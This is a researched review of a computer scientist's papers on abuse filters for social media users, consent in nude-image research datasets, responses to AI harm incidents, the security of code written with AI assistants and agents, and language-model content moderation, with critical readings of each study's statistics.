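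Under the proposal, a platform would check the comments, tags and private messages a user receives and move suspected abuse to a single dashboard. The user could ignore it, report it, block the sender or return a harmless message to the inbox. A user who found this too upsetting could ask a friend to go through the messages instead. The system would also keep a record of the abuse, which could help a user who later needed evidence.

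Some platforms already offer parts of this. Reddit has a harassment filter for its volunteer moderators, and the company says 72% of its largest communities have adopted it. Twitch says 80% of channels use its automatic filter and Shield Mode, up from 20% in 2022. These figures show that people want such tools, but they don't measure how much abuse the tools catch. According to Consumer Reports, no major platform gives ordinary users one place to review everything it has filtered.

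Outside developers have tried to provide the filtering that platforms don't, but they depend on the platforms. None of the three tools for individuals that the report describes still works as its makers intended. X disabled two of them, Block Party and TRFilter, by changing developers' access and prices. The report therefore recommends that platforms either build the filter themselves or guarantee free access to people who will.

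Kumar interviewed former Twitter staff about why platforms hadn't done this. Anika Navaroli, who had also worked at Twitch, said that companies wouldn't take engineers off a profitable product to work on abuse, even when safety teams were at their strongest. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, told Kumar and Grauer that advertisers push companies to moderate more. Both may be right, because advertisers dislike appearing next to abuse but have less reason to care about abuse in private messages, where a personal filter could help a lot.

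The report accepted that abuse is harder to detect than spam. Its meaning depends more on context, classifiers can be biased against some groups, and slang changes quickly. Language models have improved detection, especially when given the whole conversation, but the report considered them too expensive for widespread use. Prices have fallen sharply since, so cost is a weaker objection now.

A user who never opens a separate folder for abuse may miss a credible threat, so the report recommends flagging particularly dangerous messages, much as the journalists who tested PressProtect had wanted. It also states that personal filters must not replace a platform's own moderation, since that would leave the targets of abuse to do the company's work. This concern is realistic because Meta had recently reduced its automatic moderation and begun to rely more on users' reports, and a company doing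 that could present personal filters as a substitute.

### Nude images in research

Researchers usually train nudity detectors, another kind of protective filter, on photographs of real people. In *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues, 2025), Kumar and his five co-authors argue that these researchers often commit image-based sexual abuse themselves, which includes sharing intimate images without consent.

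A review of 153 computer science papers that used real nude images found that none discussed whether the people in the pictures had consented. More than half printed nude images as examples, sometimes with the faces visible, and five made new datasets of such images public. Almost two thirds of the papers created a dataset, and a fifth of those didn't mention where the images came from.

Some researchers sought out abusive material. Cintaqia and colleagues found papers whose images came from Reddit forums devoted to sexual violence, which Reddit has since banned, and one that described its images as coming from hidden cameras. In a few papers, the search terms were broad enough to bring in pictures of minors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) has also warned of known child sexual abuse material in datasets of this type, and considers the problem largely preventable.

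Many people willingly post nude pictures of themselves, but Cintaqia and colleagues argue that agreeing to post a picture on one site isn't agreeing to let strangers label it and print it in a journal. For research that uses nude images, they propose a data trust, a collection of images from people who have given informed consent and can help decide how researchers use it.

Training detectors on volunteers' pictures would deal with the problem of consent, but it might make the detectors less accurate. The pictures may not look much like those taken by hidden cameras, so the detectors could miss some of the most harmful images. Researchers could measure how large this effect is before deciding whether it justifies using other images. They could adopt the other lessons immediately, because they can report how well a detector works without printing nude photographs.

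The review appeared twice in 2025 with the same title and authors, once as a position paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS and once as a two-page summary at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. The summary refers readers to a longer version. Kumar's August 2025 CV lists the AIES paper under a different title, "Abuse in the Name of 'Safety'". These are almost certainly one study, which the same team first presented at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024.

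### After an AI system causes harm

Kumar also contributed to *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a study of what happens after an AI system hurts someone. The researchers examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public, volunteer-maintained collection of AI controversies. They developed a list of possible responses by reading 200 of the cases, then used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to look for those responses in the whole collection.

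The most common response, in 51% of incidents, was a statement from those responsible. Only 15% of incidents led to any remedy for the people affected, and compensation was mentioned in 6%. Changes meant to prevent further harm followed 28% of incidents, but a product or feature was withdrawn in only 4%.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that most responses are symbolic. Their evidence probably makes the responses look somewhat worse than they are, because it comes mainly from news stories, and journalists are more likely to cover a scandal than a private settlement a year later. The figures for the rarest categories are the least certain. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human readers on 87% of the actions in a test sample, and a small number of wrong labels could noticeably change a figure as low as 4%.

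## Experiments on AI code assistants and AI content moderation

Kumar's two best-known papers on AI are closer to laboratory experiments than to his measurements of live systems. In one, he and his co-authors randomly gave some programmers an AI assistant and compared their code with the other participants' code. In the other, they compared language models' decisions with those of human moderators and raters. All the models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but newer studies have revisited the same questions.

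### Writing code with an assistant

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, which first appeared online in 2022, Perry, Srivastava, Kumar and Boneh (2023) recruited 54 people. After excluding those who failed a screening question or quit, they had 47 participants, 85% of them students. They gave 33 participants an assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and the other 14 worked without one. All participants could search the web and knew the problems were related to security.

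The team scored five tasks and dropped a sixth because its wording was too vague. This is how often each group wrote a secure answer:

| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

In the file task, participants had to write a function that opens files in a folder called "/safedir" and refuses all others. The assistant often suggested checking whether the path starts with "/safedir". This check correctly accepts "/safedir/notes.txt" and rejects "/etc/passwd", but it is unsafe. In a path, ".." means "go up one folder", so "/safedir/../etc/passwd" passes the check but leads to the forbidden file. A safe function works out where the path leads, including through any links to other folders, before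 checking it. One participant explicitly told the assistant not to open files outside the folder, got the faulty check, and accepted it.

In the database task, the danger was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something else, such as a name. The assistant's code often inserted the name directly into the command, so the database could run whatever the attacker had typed. Perry and colleagues report this flaw in 36% of answers from the assistant group and 7% from the control group, a statistically significant difference. But a table in the same paper lists 21% for the control group. That group had only 14 people, so 7% is one person and 21% is three, and with three the difference would no longer be significant.

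On every task, the assistant group also rated its answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated its own. One participant, unsure about a detail of cryptography, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

The evidence that the assistant caused the insecure code is weaker than the table suggests. Perry and colleagues also ran regressions that accounted for participants' programming experience, student status and security training. Because testing five tasks raises the chance of a false positive, they required a p-value below 0.01 for each task. No task met that threshold, though the encryption task was closest at 0.018. When they pooled all the tasks, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Even that p-value may be too low, because the calculation seems to treat five answers from one person as if they came from five people. The abstract's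 claim that assistant users wrote "significantly less secure code" is too strong. The results for four of the five tasks do lean in that direction, so the study is a reasonable warning, but it isn't conclusive.

The researchers acknowledge that students may not behave like professional developers, and that nobody's job depended on the results. They suggest that assistants could add language about security to users' requests, since only 1% of participants' prompts mentioned it. They also recommend that code editors show warnings from a library's documentation, and that companies train models only on code that passes security checks.

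### Newer trials and coding agents

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 44 professional developers. Each completed one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. On the harder task, connecting an app to a Gmail account, Copilot raised the share of working solutions from 45% to 91% and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23.

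Nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot, even though the researchers had told participants they would check for security. Copilot had no significant effect on the security flaws or on how secure people believed their code was. This doesn't refute the earlier study, because the overall pass rate couldn't get any worse with Copilot when everyone failed without it. Only the counts of particular flaws could have shown harm, and those barely differed. The trial does show that code written without AI can be a very low baseline, even when professionals write it.

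Egli and Balebako (2026) write in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that other comparisons of human and AI code contradict one another. They attribute some of the disagreement to unequal tests. In one study, a single programmer wrote all of the human code.

Copilot ran on GPT-4o in the 2026 trial, so the results provide little evidence about today's coding agents, which can write whole programs that the user may never read. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 186 features that human programmers had originally written with a security flaw. The best combination, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the features but secure code for only 11.8%.

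Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six newer agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Five of the agents produced working code about 90% of the time, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced working and secure code for only 25.1% of tasks. Some of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model was used to help write the tests and was also evaluated on them, though it ranked in the middle.

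The benchmarks show that agents often repeat known mistakes when nobody mentions security. They don't show that agents write less secure code than people, because both teams chose tasks where the original human code was vulnerable. The first human attempt would therefore have scored zero.

The mistakes from the 2022 experiment are still common. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the agents wrote working, secure code in about 24% of attempts at tasks involving file paths, and a similar share of those involving injection. The rate was 0.7% when the code had to withhold information that the instructions didn't identify as private. Testing their own work didn't necessarily help. The agent Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks for one file, found and fixed a bug, and then passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the code worked, but it failed all four security tests because it had only looked for ways the program might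 malfunction.

Asking for secure code helps, as Perry and colleagues had hoped. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by more than 15 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one.

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI build 100 web applications each, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without. The paragraph cut the number of problems reported by automated scanners by about a third. It also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications relied on, which brought in more serious known flaws. One reason is that the paragraph asked for secure passwords and sessions, and the agents often added login systems to applications that had no users. Because the scanners also report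 false alarms, the number of real weaknesses may not have fallen by a third.

People seldom ask for security, though. Only two of the 44 developers in Mousavi and colleagues' trial deliberately raised it with Copilot. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional engineers, found that those who use AI now think about security more when reviewing code than when writing it. An agent that includes a security instruction by default would probably help more people than advice to write better prompts.

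### Moderating Reddit with GPT-3.5

In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) tested whether a language model could enforce a community's own rules. They gave GPT-3.5 the description and rules of each of 95 Reddit communities and asked whether it would remove real comments posted there. For each community, they aimed to use 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 they had left up.

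In the median community, 64% of GPT-3.5's decisions matched the moderators'. It was usually right when it flagged a comment (83% precision), but it missed most of the comments that moderators had removed (40% recall).

Accuracy varied widely: it was 82% on r/movies but only 38.5% on r/askscience, which the researchers describe as worse than a coin toss. The 38.5% is odd because the 87% precision and 11% recall they also report for r/askscience would give an accuracy of about 55% on an evenly split sample. The sample probably contained more removed comments than it should have. The low recall is still a serious failure, and a likely reason is that moderators there need expert knowledge to judge an answer.

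The model also changed during the project. With OpenAI's March version, median recall was 63% and precision 75% on the same comments with the same prompts. A moderator who had tested that version and then switched to the June one would have missed many more bad comments. Jigsaw's unrecorded changes to Perspective created the same kind of problem.

### From a balanced test to live comments

Moderators on real forums leave most comments up. Kumar and colleagues therefore collected new comments in late 2023 and ran the model on samples from 62 communities, where moderators removed about 2% of comments on average. Recall fell to 29% and precision to 6.2%, but accuracy rose to 90%.

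Suppose there are 10,000 comments and moderators remove 200. With 29% recall, the model catches 58 of them and misses 142. If those 58 make up 6.2% of the comments it flags, it flags about 935 in total, including 877 that moderators left up. That makes 1,019 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, an accuracy of about 90%, compared with 98% for a program that never removed anything.

In both tests, the model flagged roughly 9% of the comments that moderators had kept. On an evenly split sample, that rate produces few false alarms for each correct removal. The live forums had 49 kept comments for every removed one, so the same rate produced many more false alarms for each correct removal.

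Kumar and colleagues reply that precision is a poor measure here because moderators overlook many comments that break the rules. They cite a study of another tool, Crossmod, in which moderators said they would have removed 95% of the flagged comments they had originally left up. But Crossmod learned from past removals, while GPT-3.5 had only the written rules, so the researchers' own check is probably a better guide. They reviewed comments that the model seemed to have flagged wrongly on r/worldnews and agreed with the model on 48% of them. If that rate held for the live comments, about half of the 935 flags would be justified. That might be good enough to suggest comments for a human to review, but not to delete them automatically.

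Context also affected GPT-3.5's decisions. One comment it flagged as hate speech was defending Jewish people against a stereotype. When the researchers reran the model on the comments it had misclassified, this time including the comment each was replying to, it corrected 35% of its mistakes. They didn't rerun its correct decisions, so they couldn't tell whether the added context would have made any of those wrong.

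The moderators' decisions are themselves an uncertain standard. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed about one case in seven. Many of these disputes were humans reversing crude automatic filters, so people disagreed with each other less often than that. One filter, part of a ban on discussing transgender topics, removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren". The communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so the dispute rate may be lower elsewhere.

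Alipour and colleagues then asked six language models to predict the final decisions. The best model scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators hadn't disputed and 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed. These scores are averages of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. Random guessing would get about 0.5, so the model was barely better than chance on the disputed cases.

Models can look better when people judge their reasoning instead of comparing their decisions with a log. In *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) had six open models check posts on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, against each server's rules. Experts found the models reliable and useful.

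### Detecting toxicity and the suggested plateau

Kumar and colleagues also tested language models on 10,000 comments from the 2021 toxicity survey, half of which the participants had rated as toxic. GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro had F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.75, compared with 0.64 for Perspective at its best setting.

That gap exaggerates the models' advantage. On an evenly split sample, a program that labelled every comment toxic would get an F1 score of 0.67, higher than Perspective's. A fairer comparison is how often a system gives a toxic comment a higher score than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Perspective scored 0.76 on that measure, and the three newer models scored 0.77 to 0.81. The researchers had also used Perspective's scores to choose contentious comments for the survey, which probably made the test harder for Perspective than for the newer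 models.

The models depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers left out the definition of toxicity, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 84% to 13%.

The larger models did little better than GPT-3, so Kumar and colleagues suggested that performance might be reaching a plateau and that even larger models might not improve moderation much. Another explanation is that the test limited how well any model could score. The correct answer for each comment was the median of five people's ratings, and the survey participants had disagreed about most of the comments, so even a perfect reader couldn't always predict how five particular people would rate one.

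The 2026 results on disputed cases fit this explanation. Alipour and colleagues found that when human moderators disagreed about a comment, its text was less predictive of the final decision, and in their abstract they call work on improving the models for such cases "unpromising". That claim is too strong, since they tested only six models, including smaller commercial ones such as GPT-5 Mini, and gave them little of the surrounding conversation. They also studied removals, which can be for spam or bad formatting as well as toxicity. Nobody in these studies has rerun the 2023 toxicity test on the strongest current models, so the plateau remains a guess based on four older ones.

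Many websites will soon have to replace Perspective, and Jigsaw says it won't directly help them migrate. They would benefit from testing any new model on a representative sample of their own comments, and from testing it again whenever the model changes.

### Kumar's public statements on AI

Kumar doesn't appear to have given interviews or made public statements about AI risk, alignment or regulation. His UC San Diego profile doesn't mention AI.

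His papers show a practical interest in what happens when people use these systems. In *Watch Your Language*, he and his co-authors call their view of AI moderation "tempered but optimistic" and say that such moderation still needs human review. The code study's advice also concerns products and their users. Neither paper takes a position on how governments should regulate AI or whether advanced systems might escape human control.
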